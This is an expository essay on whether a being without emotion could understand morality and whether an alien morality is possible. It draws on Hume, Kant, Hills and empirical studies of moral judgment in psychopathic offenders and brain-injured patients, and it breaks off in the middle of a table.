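# Moral understanding without feeling, and the possibility of an alien morality

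## What the two questions ask, and how Hume and Kant answered the first

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are, what (if anything) makes them true, and how anyone could know that they are. It asks what a person is doing when they call a lie wrong, and what sort of mind that takes, rather than whether lying is wrong. Two of its questions concern minds unlike the ordinary human one. The first is whether a being without emotion or sympathy could understand morality, or could at best learn to sort acts into right and wrong without understanding the difference. The second is whether other creatures or machines could have a morality that human beings could not understand at all.

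The first question has an everyday version. Suppose Clara tells her friend Tom in confidence that she is looking for another job, and Tom tells their manager, hoping to please him. A colleague, Martin, hears of it and says at once that Tom did wrong. When asked why, he says that people should not repeat what others tell them in confidence, but he can't say why that matters. He is puzzled that Clara minds what Tom did more than the trouble with her manager, and he supposes that she would have no complaint if no trouble had followed. His verdict is correct, and he would probably judge most similar cases correctly, but he is missing something. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a feeling or a piece of reasoning.

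### Judging, knowing and understanding

Martin's verdict that the act was wrong is a moral judgment. It may also be knowledge, if it is true and he has good grounds for it, though these can be quite thin. Perhaps his mother, a sensible woman, told him when he was small not to repeat confidences. In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) calls such testimony "pure" when it comes without reasons, and she finds no convincing argument that it cannot pass on moral knowledge. Yet many people find it odd for an adult to take moral verdicts on trust. Her explanation is that people want moral understanding as well as knowledge, meaning that they want to grasp why an act is right or wrong.

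Hills, who had developed the idea in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), spells out this grasp as a set of abilities. To understand why Tom's act was wrong, Martin must judge that it was wrong and that some further fact is the reason (say, that Clara trusted Tom and he traded on her trust). He must also be able, in suitable circumstances, to do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why the act was wrong;
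2. explain it in his own words;
3. conclude from the reason that the act was wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case from the reason that applies there;
5. supply the reason when someone gives him the verdict;
6. supply the right reason when someone gives him the verdict on a similar case.

Martin can do a little of this. If he is told that somebody repeated a confidence, he will conclude that it was wrong. But he fails on new kinds of cases. If Tom had kept quiet but used what he knew to bid for Clara's post behind her back, Martin's rule wouldn't apply, because Tom would have repeated nothing. If Clara had confided that she meant to kill herself and Tom had called a doctor, Martin's rule would imply that Tom did wrong. Someone who understood the original betrayal would see that bidding for the post was a similar betrayal and that calling the doctor was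 not.

Hills thinks understanding is like swimming, a skill people learn by practice and seldom from a description. A friend could tell Martin that Tom was wrong *because* he betrayed Clara's trust. Martin would then know why the act was wrong, but he might still be unable to judge the next case. Paulina Sliwa disputes this separation between knowing why an act is wrong and understanding it. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience.

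That last complaint bears directly on beings without feeling, since every item on the list is an intellectual ability. A being that could do all six things, reliably and across a wide range of cases, would count as understanding morality whether or not it felt anything. Some philosophers reply that understanding itself requires feeling. Even if it does not, one can still ask whether anyone could acquire the six abilities without feelings to learn from. Virtue also requires more than the abilities on the list. Hills reports an argument by the philosopher Robert Howell that a person who relies on testimony may know that helping the needy is right and have no inclination to help, and that virtue requires the knowledge and the inclination to go together. She answers that the same thing can happen without testimony, since someone may "just see" that helping is right and not care very much.

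### What might depend on emotion

Affect is the general word for emotions, moods and felt concern, as distinct from beliefs and inferences. Sentimentalists give it an essential part in morality, while rationalists hold that reason alone can yield moral judgment and knowledge. The dispute is hard to follow without specifying what part affect is supposed to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates four claims that a sentimentalist may make about this, which have quite different consequences for a being that feels nothing.

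| Kind of sentimentalism | What it claims | Consequence for a being without feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | Emotions fundamentally explain why people make the moral judgments they make | It could not reach moral judgments by the human route |
| Judgment | A moral judgment consists, at least in part, of an emotion or a similar attitude; or else it is a judgment *about* emotional responses | It could make no moral judgments on the first version, but could on the second |
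| Epistemic | Suitable emotional responses play a central part in moral justification or understanding | It might give correct verdicts and lack the justification or the understanding |
| Metaphysical | Moral facts have to do with emotional responses | It could perhaps still discover the facts, by studying creatures that do feel |

A philosopher can hold any of these claims without the others. Anger at Tom might cause the belief that he did wrong in the way that a sour smell causes the belief that the milk is off. The belief would still be an ordinary one about a fact that has nothing to do with anger, so the explanatory claim would be true and the judgment and metaphysical claims false. Or wrongness might exist whatever anyone felt, and humans might detect it through emotion, in which case the epistemic claim would be true and the metaphysical one false. If instead the wrongness of an act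 just is its tendency to anger impartial people, the metaphysical claim would be true and the epistemic one false, because a researcher who had never been angry could establish with a questionnaire that an act was wrong. And someone who thinks that calling Tom's act wrong expresses anger may well deny that there are any moral facts for anger to constitute.

Much of the recent psychology concerns only the explanatory claim. Jonathan Haidt holds that flashes of feeling cause most moral judgments and that people find their reasons afterwards. Joshua May has replied that stray emotions, such as disgust at a foul smell in the room, shift these judgments only slightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sentimentalists can accept this because their better evidence is that people condemn the kinds of things that anger them anyway. That seems right, but even if Haidt is entirely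 right, he has shown only how humans usually reach moral judgments. A different kind of mind might still be able to reach them by reasoning.

The early sentimentalists did not think feeling was enough either. The Earl of Shaftesbury, who began the modern tradition, held that even the kindest dog cannot be virtuous, because it cannot reflect on its own affections and come to like or dislike them.

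### Hume's sympathy, step by step

The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that moral distinctions come from reason and traced them to sympathy. He used the word to mean a process by which one person comes to feel what another feels, not pity or kindness. Psychologists now distinguish affective empathy, which is sharing another person's feeling, from perspective-taking, which is working out what another person thinks or feels. Either ability can fail while the other still works.

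The process begins with evidence. Hume points out in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* that nobody perceives another person's passion directly. People infer it from its effects, such as Clara's shaking voice or her silence when Tom comes in, or from its causes. Hume expects that if he were present before a surgical operation, in an age without anaesthetics, the sight of the bandages and the heating irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

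From such signs the witness forms an idea of the passion, and then the idea turns into the passion. Hume explains this change most fully in *Of the love of fame*, an earlier section of the same book, *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). At first the witness merely conceives that someone else is in distress, as he might conceive any other matter of fact. But for Hume an idea differs from an impression (his word for a sensation or feeling as one actually has it) only in force and vivacity. The thought of grief is a faint copy of grief, and it becomes grief if something makes it lively enough. The extra liveliness, according to Hume, comes from the witness's consciousness of himself, which is always vivid and enlivens his ideas of whatever is closely related to him. Hence people sympathise most readily with those who resemble them, are near them or belong to their family.

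Hume explains how shared feeling becomes moral approval by turning from single acts to lasting traits of character. Loyalty tends to please the people who deal with a loyal man. A witness who considers the trait in general, leaving his own interest aside, comes to share their pleasure through sympathy, and this is why he calls the trait a virtue. Treachery tends to cause uneasiness, which the witness shares in the same way, and so he calls it a vice. Tom's act counts against him because it is a sign of a lasting trait in his character.

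Hume himself raises the objection that sympathy weakens with distance while esteem does not. An Englishman feels more for his neighbours than for people in China, yet he approves of the same qualities in both places. A master may feel more warmly towards his diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without concluding that the servant deserves more praise. Hume answers that people could hardly discuss character if each judged from his own position. They therefore settle on "steady and general points of view", from which they sympathise with whoever has dealings with the person being judged, friend or stranger. They make a similar allowance for bad luck, and think no worse of a man's honesty because he is in a dungeon and can benefit nobody. The correction is imperfect. Hume writes that experience teaches people to correct their sentiments, or at least their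 language where the sentiments are too stubborn to change.

This is a larger concession than it looks. A reader who condemns a crime in ancient Rome may feel very little, but he judges it by knowing that it would move him if it had happened in his own street. Could someone with no feelings treat every case this way? He would have no sentiments of his own to correct, and would have to go by what he knew of other people's. Hume says that if human beings had no natural sentiment of approval and blame, words such as "praise-worthy" and "odious" would be as unintelligible as an unknown language. But he is arguing there against the theory that clever politicians invented morality, and he has in mind a whole species without the sentiment. A single unfeeling man among people who feel is a harder case for Hume, because he can learn the words from how others use them. On Hume's account, however, he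 could not get from the idea of Clara's distress to anything that would make Tom's conduct matter to him.

### Kant's philanthropist

Immanuel Kant put the contrary view in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes a philanthropist who ordinarily delights in spreading joy, until grief extinguishes all his sympathy. The man can still help people in need, but their distress no longer touches him because he is busy with his own. He tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps them anyway, solely because it is his duty. Kant holds that his action has genuine moral worth only now. Kant adds a second man, honest but cold by temperament, who is indifferent to the sufferings of others, perhaps because he bears his own patiently. Kant holds that this man too can find in himself a source of higher worth than a good-natured temperament could supply.

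Kant allows that sympathy deserves praise and encouragement. But he objects that, like the love of honour, it leads to the right act only by luck, when it happens to favour something that duty also requires. Strictly speaking, the story of the philanthropist is about the worth of motives. It also bears on understanding, because Kant assumes that the philanthropist can still tell that he ought to help when he has no sympathy left.

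To tell, he can use Kant's test, which is to ask whether he could will that the principle of his action, its maxim, should become a law for everyone. Kant's example is a man in difficulties who considers making a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone in difficulties did so, nobody would believe promises and making one would become impossible, so the maxim could not be a law for everyone. The same reasoning applies to Tom. If everyone used confidences whenever they could gain by it, people would stop confiding. Martin could work this out in perfect calm, and it gives him a reason that covers more than his rule does, since it condemns scheming for Clara's post as well as gossiping to the manager.

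This may not be the right reason. Most people would say that betraying Clara is wrong because of what it does to her, and would find it strange to mention the future of confidences in general. But Kant offers more than the test of universal law. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, a late work, he holds that avoiding using other people merely as means is not enough, because a person could do that and still be indifferent to them. Everyone also has a duty to make other people's happiness an end of his own. Kant insists that this is a duty to act and to adopt purposes. He thinks nobody can have a duty to love, because love is a feeling and cannot be produced on command.

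A sentimentalist will still suspect that the philanthropist must feel something, or he would not have acted. Kant anticipated this objection. He says the man acts from respect for the moral law, and in a long footnote he grants that respect is a feeling, but one that reason produces by means of a concept. Inclination and fear come over people from outside, whereas respect arises when someone recognises that a law binds him. Respect is therefore an effect of the law and never its source. For the same reason, as *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect* explains, Kant denies that moral feeling can be the standard by which people judge. It is less clear how far the feeling motivates people to act. In *Moral Motivation in Kant*, Konstantinos Sargentis (2012) observes that Kant presents respect as both affective and intellectual, and that interpreters have drawn opposite theories of motivation from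 it. If recognising the law is enough to move a person, the feeling is a by-product, but if the feeling is what moves him, Kant is closer to the sentimentalists than the example of the philanthropist suggests.

Readers of the story can easily miss that Kant still gave feeling a necessary role. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* he says that moral feeling "supplies no knowledge", but that all consciousness of obligation presupposes it, because through it a person becomes aware that duty binds *him*. A man wholly without it would be "morally dead", with nothing left to distinguish him from an animal, though Kant denied that any such human being exists. So the philanthropist has lost his sympathy but kept his susceptibility to moral feeling. Kant plainly thought that a being without sympathy could understand morality. His account suggests that a being without any feeling might have the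 concept of a law but never feel bound by it.

### Does a moral judgment have to move anyone?

Hume argued that morality moves people to act, that reason alone moves nobody, and that moral judgments therefore do not come from reason alone. Kant accepts that morality moves people but rejects the claim about reason, and his theory of respect is an attempt to show how reason could move someone without the help of inclination. A third party can instead dispute the premise that morality moves people, and say that people sometimes make perfectly good moral judgments without being moved to act.

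The thesis at issue is motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is, at least if rational, motivated to avoid it. Other motives can outweigh this one, so a man may think his affair wrong and continue it, as long as the judgment gives him some motivation to stop. The rationality condition allows for people who temporarily lose this motivation through depression or exhaustion. Externalists deny the thesis and hold that moral judgment commonly comes with motivation but can occur without it, even in a rational person.

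Suppose Martin would also pass on a confidence if it benefited him, and would feel no reluctance. An internalist has to conclude that Martin is irrational or that he does not sincerely judge Tom's act wrong. Perhaps he means only that it is the kind of act other people call wrong. An externalist can accept that he sincerely judges it wrong. Psychologists have since looked for people like Martin among psychopathic offenders and patients with emotions dulled by brain injury.

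Internalism ties moral judgment to motivation, so it rules out moral judgment in a being without feeling only if motivation requires feeling. Hume makes a claim of this kind when he writes that without pleasure and pain, people become "in a great measure" incapable of desire or action. Someone who thinks a being could have and pursue goals without any feeling can accept internalism and still allow that such a being makes moral judgments.

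### How different could a morality be?

The first question was whether an unusual mind could understand human morality. The second is whether humans could understand the morality of such a mind, and answering it requires some measure of how much that morality might differ from human ones.

The smallest difference is in verdicts. Imagine beings who care about trust as people do, but who hold that the duty to keep a secret lapses after a year, because they have found that older secrets do more harm than good. Their conclusion is alien, but a human being who learned what they know might come to share it. A larger difference is in values. Other beings might see nothing good in trust between individuals and care above all that no member of the group should know what another does not. They would think Tom did well, and no further fact about Clara would change their minds. The largest difference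 is in concepts. A morality might depend on concepts that human beings cannot form, so nobody can give a proper example. Human observers might record which acts these beings condemned, and even learn to predict the next condemnation, without ever seeing what the acts had in common. They would then understand that morality roughly as Martin understands betrayal.

"Understand" is ambiguous here. An anthropologist can use a people's history and beliefs about the gods to explain why they forbid a certain food, yet see nothing wrong in eating it. The anthropologist understands why they *think* it is wrong. Moral understanding in Hills's sense is more demanding, because nobody can understand why an act is wrong unless it is wrong. An anthropologist may therefore fully understand values that humans cannot share, but whether anyone can have moral understanding of them depends on whether there is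 any truth in them.

It also matters whether a morality is hard or impossible for human beings to understand. An argument may be too long for anyone to check in a lifetime, even though a clever student could check any single step. More time, better teachers or a division of labour would help. A morality is impossible to understand only if no amount of help would suffice, because human minds lack something that understanding it requires. Failure so far cannot establish this, since a student who is only baffled looks much the same from outside as one who lacks the capacity. Anyone who claims that a morality is beyond all human understanding therefore has to say what human minds lack.

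Metaethical theories differ on whether there could be an alien morality. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels or thinks about them. If so, it is hard to see what would guarantee that humans can grasp all such truths, any more than all the truths of physics. Constructivists hold that moral truths are those that follow from the practical standpoint of agents who value things. If valuing anything at all brings certain commitments, every agent has them, human or not. If everything depends on what an agent happens to value, beings with other values have other moral truths.

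Kant held that the moral law must be valid "not merely for human beings but for all rational beings in general". He asks by what right anyone could make a law for every rational being out of something that holds only under the contingent conditions of humanity. On this view, rational aliens could reach verdicts that surprise human beings, since they would apply the law to other needs and circumstances, but they could not have a different basic law. Hume's theory does not rule out a different basic morality. It relies on sympathy, which depends on a resemblance between minds, and Hume thought human beings resemble each other so closely that nobody meets a passion in others without some parallel in himself. If a creature's approval rested on a passion with no human parallel, a human witness could observe the outward signs but could not form an idea of the passion, having no feeling of his own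 from which to form it.

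## Psychopathic offenders: moral judgment with little feeling for others

Psychopathic offenders are probably the real people who most resemble Martin, the fictional man who condemned Tom's betrayal without seeing why it mattered to Clara. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose traits include superficial charm, lack of empathy, guiltlessness, dishonesty and poor impulse control (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*). The British physician James Prichard called it "moral insanity" in 1837, and many people still think psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong.

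Psychopaths have weaker feelings for others than most people. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, their bodies react less to other people's distress, and they are worse at recognising sad and frightened faces. They seem to perform normally on tests of inferring what someone else thinks, provided the tests don't involve feelings. So their affective empathy is impaired, but their perspective-taking is largely intact. In Hume's terms, a psychopath could infer that Clara is upset, though he might miss the signs in her face, but the idea of her distress would not turn into distress of his own.

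The usual measure of psychopathy in prisons is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. A rater interviews the prisoner for 60 to 90 minutes, reads his file, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a total of 0 to 40. *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) counted men who scored 30 or more as psychopaths and men who scored 20 or less as non-psychopaths. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) used a cutoff of 26 for a Dutch sample.

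Some of the items, known together as Factor 1, concern a man's feelings and his manner with other people, such as shallow affect, lack of remorse and glibness. Factor 2 covers impulsiveness, early behaviour problems and living off others. Researchers often divide the two factors into four facets, one of which is specifically affective. Because the total combines both factors, a man can reach a high score largely through his conduct. In Young and colleagues' psychopathic group, the average total was 31.7, with 17.0 points from Factor 2 and 11.4 from Factor 1. Much of the research relies on the total, which is a rough guide to how little someone feels for others.

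### Rules that an authority can waive

The test that began the modern debate was originally for children. An experimenter describes a pupil who talks in class and another who hits a classmate, and asks of each act whether it was wrong, how serious it was and why. The important question is whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2013) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three usually say talking would then be fine but hitting would not. Psychologists call a wrong "moral" if it would still be wrong with the teacher's permission and "conventional" if it wouldn't, and they call the test the moral/conventional task. Tom's betrayal would count as a moral wrong, since his manager could not make it acceptable by allowing staff to repeat confidences.

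In a 1995 study, the psychologist James Blair gave the task to a small sample of psychopaths. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them as psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. They tended to say that both kinds of transgression would remain wrong no matter who permitted them, although one might have expected them to treat hitting as merely against the rules, like talking in class.

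Blair argued that because psychopaths do not empathise with victims, they do not see suffering as a reason against an act when no rule forbids it. To them, hitting someone and parking on a double yellow line are both simply against the rules. This explains why his patients did not distinguish moral from conventional transgressions, but not why they treated all of them as moral. Blair suggested that they wanted to be released and were trying to show how seriously they now took rules of every kind.

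This extra assumption is a problem for the rest of the explanation, because a patient who fully understood the distinction could have exaggerated for the same reason. Levy mentions another reading, in which psychopaths think all norms are moral, rather than all conventional. A later study of adolescent offenders, 45 of them with high psychopathy scores, only partly supported Blair. The high scorers distinguished the two kinds of transgression as well as the others did under the ordinary rules, but less well once the experimenters changed the rules.

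In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate. They gave 109 prisoners with varying psychopathy scores a list of transgressions and told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules. The prisoners had to decide which half, so they couldn't impress the experimenters by calling everything seriously wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, and the researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. With 109 people, the researchers could have missed a weak relation, but probably not the gross failure that Blair's result seemed to show.

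Some of the narrower subscales did predict performance, however. Levy reports that prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet did worse. This matters because that facet comes closer than the total score to measuring what Blair had in mind. But testing several subscales can turn up a relation with one of them by chance.

Levy objects that the forced choice made the task easier because the prisoners knew how many items belonged in each category. But someone who assigned the items at random would still get only about half of them right, so a prisoner who did well must have had some way of telling the two kinds apart. The test does not show whether, without the forced choice, he would say that hitting is wrong even if the authorities permit it. He may think only that hitting fits that description better than talking in class does.

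Levy suspects that performance depended largely on intelligence, since a clever person can pick up the pattern in how others use the word "wrong". He attributes 54 per cent of the variance in performance to intelligence. That would imply a correlation of about 0.73 between the two, which is remarkably high for a task that young children can do. In their abstract, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl don't give this figure and mention IQ only as one of several variables that explained performance, so the 54 per cent may be the share explained by several predictors together. Levy's argument requires only that intelligence helped.

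His more serious objection is that the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked his patients for their own opinions. The prisoners who were told that exactly half the acts were wrong in effect had to predict which ones normal people would pick. An anthropologist could do this well in a society whose morality she rejected. In a 2014 follow-up, the same psychologists made the related complaint that the traditional task does not separate the rules a person endorses from the rules he knows his society has.

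There are also doubts about what the task measures in anyone. Levy points out that boxers can waive their right not to be hit, and that pinching someone hurts but is less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour. A believer who thinks acts are wrong because God forbids them makes all morality depend on an authority. That theory would make them fail the test, though they might understand betrayal very well.

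### Dilemmas and accidents

Other researchers have asked psychopaths to judge sacrificial dilemmas, which are stories in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, someone can pull a lever to divert it towards one person. In another, someone can push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. More people approve of pulling the lever than of pushing the man. If people disapprove of pushing because they react emotionally to killing with their own hands, psychopaths should be more likely to approve of it.

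Cima and colleagues wondered whether psychopaths would accept hands-on harms in moral dilemmas more readily than other people, as patients with frontal brain damage do. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 men from the general population. In a stress test, the hormone cortisol rose significantly in both comparison groups but not in the psychopaths, which suggests that the psychopaths' emotional responses were unusually flat. Yet they answered 21 dilemmas much as the others did. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than hands-on ones, and the overall difference between groups was not significant (p = 0.81). Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

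The evidence is too weak for so firm a conclusion. Fourteen men is a very small sample, and in four of the eleven dilemmas where the sacrifice would benefit other people, the psychopaths accepted it 20 to 40 percentage points more often. A larger sample might have shown a real difference. The reported PCL-R scores have a mean of 27.08 and a standard deviation of 8.61, which is impossible if everyone met the cut-off of 26. Either the figures contain a mistake or some of the men scored below the cut-off. And because each dilemma used the wording "Would you" do it, the men had to predict their own conduct rather than judge it.

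That wording may matter. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 French students whether a sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. Students with more psychopathic traits were no more likely to call it acceptable, but they were more likely to say they would do it. Ten extra points on the affective and interpersonal items raised the odds of saying they would by about half. Tassy and colleagues suggest that this difference between judgment and choice explains the conflicting results of earlier research, and they count Cima's study among those that asked what is moral. But Cima and colleagues asked what the men would do, so on this theory they should have found a difference.

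Even when psychopaths favour the sacrifice, it may be because they care less about killing the one rather than because they care more about the five. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) think the first explanation much more likely. To separate the two, they use four versions of the same story. In two of them, a hospital director can stop a virus by giving a patient a drug that will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two, the moral norm requires action instead of forbidding it, and the director must take the patient out of quarantine for treatment to follow it, at the risk of spreading the virus.

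The model assumes that a person decides by the consequences with probability *C*. If he doesn't, he follows the norm with probability *N*, and if he does neither, he does nothing with probability *I*. The chance that he gives the drug is *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) if the virus is deadly, and (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) if it is mild. The difference between the two is *C*, his sensitivity to consequences. Researchers can use the quarantine versions to estimate *N* and *I* as well. Gawronski and Ng report that people high in psychopathy are less sensitive to moral norms, which fits the less flattering interpretation.

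Marshall and colleagues pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation. Its correlation with unusual moral reasoning was 0.10, or about 1 per cent of the variation. Moral reasoning was measured with tests in which people typically rank reasons, such as those for and against a man stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.16 would take roughly 300 participants, which helps to explain why small studies have had conflicting results. The analysis did not cover the moral/conventional task.

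A small average effect may conceal larger effects in opposite directions. *Rational, emotional, or both*, a 2021 study, found that the four facets of the PCL-R had contrasting relations with moral decisions, which could cancel out in the total score. Researchers still disagree about whether psychopaths have deficits in moral judgment. A 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues found no consistent evidence that they do, but Luke, Neumann and Gawronski (2021) challenged the review in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*.

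Young and colleagues gave 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic prisoners 48 short stories that varied what a person intended and what happened. In one, Grace puts white powder into her friend's coffee. In the accident version, the container is labelled "sugar", but the powder is poison and the friend dies. In the attempt version, the label reads "toxic" and Grace believes it, but the powder is sugar and the friend is fine. The prisoners rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable).

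| What happened | Psychopaths' mean rating | Non-psychopaths' mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intended and caused | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Harm intended, none caused | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Harm caused by accident | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| No harm intended or caused | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The two groups' ratings are nearly identical except for accidents, which the psychopaths judged more leniently by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. This difference is at the edge of statistical significance, but it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories. Young and colleagues suggest that the death of Grace's friend upsets ordinary people, which makes them judge Grace more harshly even though they know Grace meant no harm, and that psychopaths feel little of this effect. If so, the checklist's emotional factor should predict leniency better than its antisocial factor, but across all 64 men tested, both had the same weak correlation with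 leniency (0.19).

It is also unclear whether the psychopaths were wrong about Grace. She had good reason to believe the label, and Young and colleagues acknowledge that people still tend to judge such an act somewhat wrong even when the person could not have foreseen the harm. A philosopher who thinks people deserve blame only when they are at fault would agree with the psychopaths. Their ratings may show less feeling for the victim without showing less understanding of what Grace did. The finding also may not hold for all psychopaths. The researchers tested only white men because earlier studies had not found the same laboratory deficits in African-American prisoners.

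*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* describes three studies in which psychopathic traits impaired judgments about causing fear but had little effect on judgments about physical harm. This is roughly what one would expect of someone who had learned moral rules without much sympathy. They would have heard that hitting people is wrong, and they could see a bruise, but they would find it harder to see what is wrong with a threat if other people's fear meant little to them. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, found a similar pattern among 222 prisoners. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but no less support to other values such as loyalty and respect for authority.

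### Whether psychopaths refute rationalism

The philosopher Shaun Nichols used Blair's result to argue against rationalism. If moral judgment came from reason alone, he argued, people who reason normally should make normal moral judgments. Psychopaths reason normally, but they do not grasp that hitting someone is a different kind of wrong from talking in class. Nichols concluded that moral judgment must depend on feeling, which psychopaths lack. The premise that they reason normally has some support, since the psychopaths in Young's study had an average IQ of 101.6 and the non-psychopaths 102.1.

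Later evidence has weakened the premise about moral judgment the most. If the forced-choice result is right, psychopaths can draw the distinction, and Nichols has no failure to explain. He could make a narrower claim, that psychopaths misjudge cases in which the victim's fear or distress makes the act wrong. The results for fear and for the affective facet support that claim, but it is mainly about how people usually learn one part of morality. Kant could accept it and still hold that someone can work out by reasoning that threats are wrong. Nichols has also argued, with Manuel Vargas, that psychopaths who cannot appreciate a victim's suffering as a reason may have other ways of gaining moral knowledge.

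Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom dispute the premise that psychopaths reason normally. An IQ test does not measure whether someone can set goals and stick to them. Kennett argues that psychopaths treat their own future interests as carelessly as other people's, and that they lack a concern to act on reasons at all. She contrasts them with autistic people, many of whom have difficulty with empathy but take duty seriously. Maibom argues that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, including trouble choosing means to their ends and attending to anything outside their immediate goal. Someone with these impairments would do badly at Kant's test, which requires him to imagine what would happen to his plan if everyone acted as he intends to.

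Some of the evidence favours Kennett and Maibom. Young and colleagues cite research in which psychopaths reasoned poorly about social contracts and about precautions, such as the rule that anyone doing a dangerous job must wear protective gear. A lack of sympathy might explain the poor reasoning about social contracts, but it could hardly explain the poor reasoning about precautions. Levy adds that psychopaths have difficulty with "mental time travel", the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. However, psychopaths seem to perform normally on tests of self-control that have no emotional content, which counts against Kennett and Maibom.

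Fear may connect psychopaths' weak emotions with their poor practical reasoning. A man who cannot vividly dread a prison sentence sees less reason to plan how to avoid one, so his bad planning could result from weak emotion. Or he may feel little dread because he does not think about next year. As long as the two defects go together, we cannot tell from his moral failures whether moral judgment requires emotion or practical reason. Nichols's argument needs someone with weak feelings and sound practical reason, and it is doubtful that psychopaths fit that description.

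Cima and colleagues argue that if psychopathic men, whose emotions are flat, give normal verdicts, then emotion cannot be causally necessary for judging moral dilemmas. This is a problem for anyone who thinks each verdict needs its own feeling, but less of a problem for Hume. Psychopaths have weak feelings rather than none, and Hume could say that they learned what to condemn from the people they grew up among, whose sympathy is normal.

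### The amoralist, and reporting what others think

Moral philosophers long ago imagined an "amoralist", who knows the moral rules but does not subscribe to them. Externalists use him as a counterexample to internalism, since he seems to judge that robbery is wrong without being moved by that judgment. Internalists answer that he uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. A psychopath who explains politely that he knew it was wrong to rob a pensioner looks like a real amoralist, and internalists can give the same answer about him.

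Levy gives a version of this answer that does not assume internalism, so he does not infer that psychopaths lack moral beliefs from their failure to act on them. He argues that knowing something requires believing it, and that someone can track how other people use "wrong" without sharing their beliefs. He concludes only that psychopaths lack an understanding of wrongness insofar as it depends on causing distress, and allows that they may have other kinds of moral knowledge. If he is right, psychopaths who are asked the right questions and have nothing to gain by pretending should deny that some moral requirements bind them, which psychologists could test.

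The existing results do not settle whether he is right. If psychopaths simply reported other people's opinions, their answers should match those opinions, and in Young's study they did in three of the four conditions. But they judged accidents more leniently than other people did, although a prisoner anxious to look reformed had no obvious motive for being lenient about a death. They may have been giving their own opinion, or trying to report other people's and getting it wrong. Cima's dilemmas are a harder test for a mimic, because society has no standard answer to many of them. The psychopaths answered them much as other men did, but they were mostly saying what they would do themselves rather than what was right.

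Even a psychopath who sincerely thinks robbery is wrong might not be a counterexample to internalism, which requires only that the judgment give him some motivation. A man with poor impulse control may feel slightly reluctant and commit the robbery anyway, and we can't tell from his criminal record whether he felt that reluctance. Internalism also applies only to rational people. If Kennett and Maibom are right, many psychopaths are not rational, so an internalist can accept that they make sincere moral judgments even if those judgments don't motivate them. A counterexample would have to be someone who reasons well, sincerely judges an act wrong and has no motivation at all to avoid it, and nobody has shown that any of these offenders meets all three conditions.

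## Brain injury that dulls emotion

Psychopathic traits usually appear early in life, so when a psychopath misjudges a threat, it is hard to tell whether he lacks a feeling he needs now or failed to learn something as a child. Studying adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom and middle of the front of the brain, makes it possible to separate the two, because these adults learned morality with ordinary feelings before losing some of them. People who lose this area on both sides in middle age keep their general intelligence and can still say what the moral and social rules are, but they show much less empathy, embarrassment and guilt than before.

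*Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) describes nine such patients. Four had burst aneurysms, four had brain tumours that surgeons removed, and one had a head injury. They were between about 33 and 59 when the damage occurred, so all had spent decades making moral judgments normally. Their families reported that they had changed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal because the fingers sweat slightly. All nine patients reacted less than normal to pictures of mutilated bodies and other disturbing scenes.

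### Six patients and fifty stories

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave six patients of this kind 50 short stories, each ending with a question about whether the participant would do a certain thing. They gave the same stories to healthy people and, because any serious brain injury might change someone's answers, to people with damage elsewhere in the brain. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) reused the stories in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, which describes the four kinds of story.

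| Kind of story | Number | Example | The six patients' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
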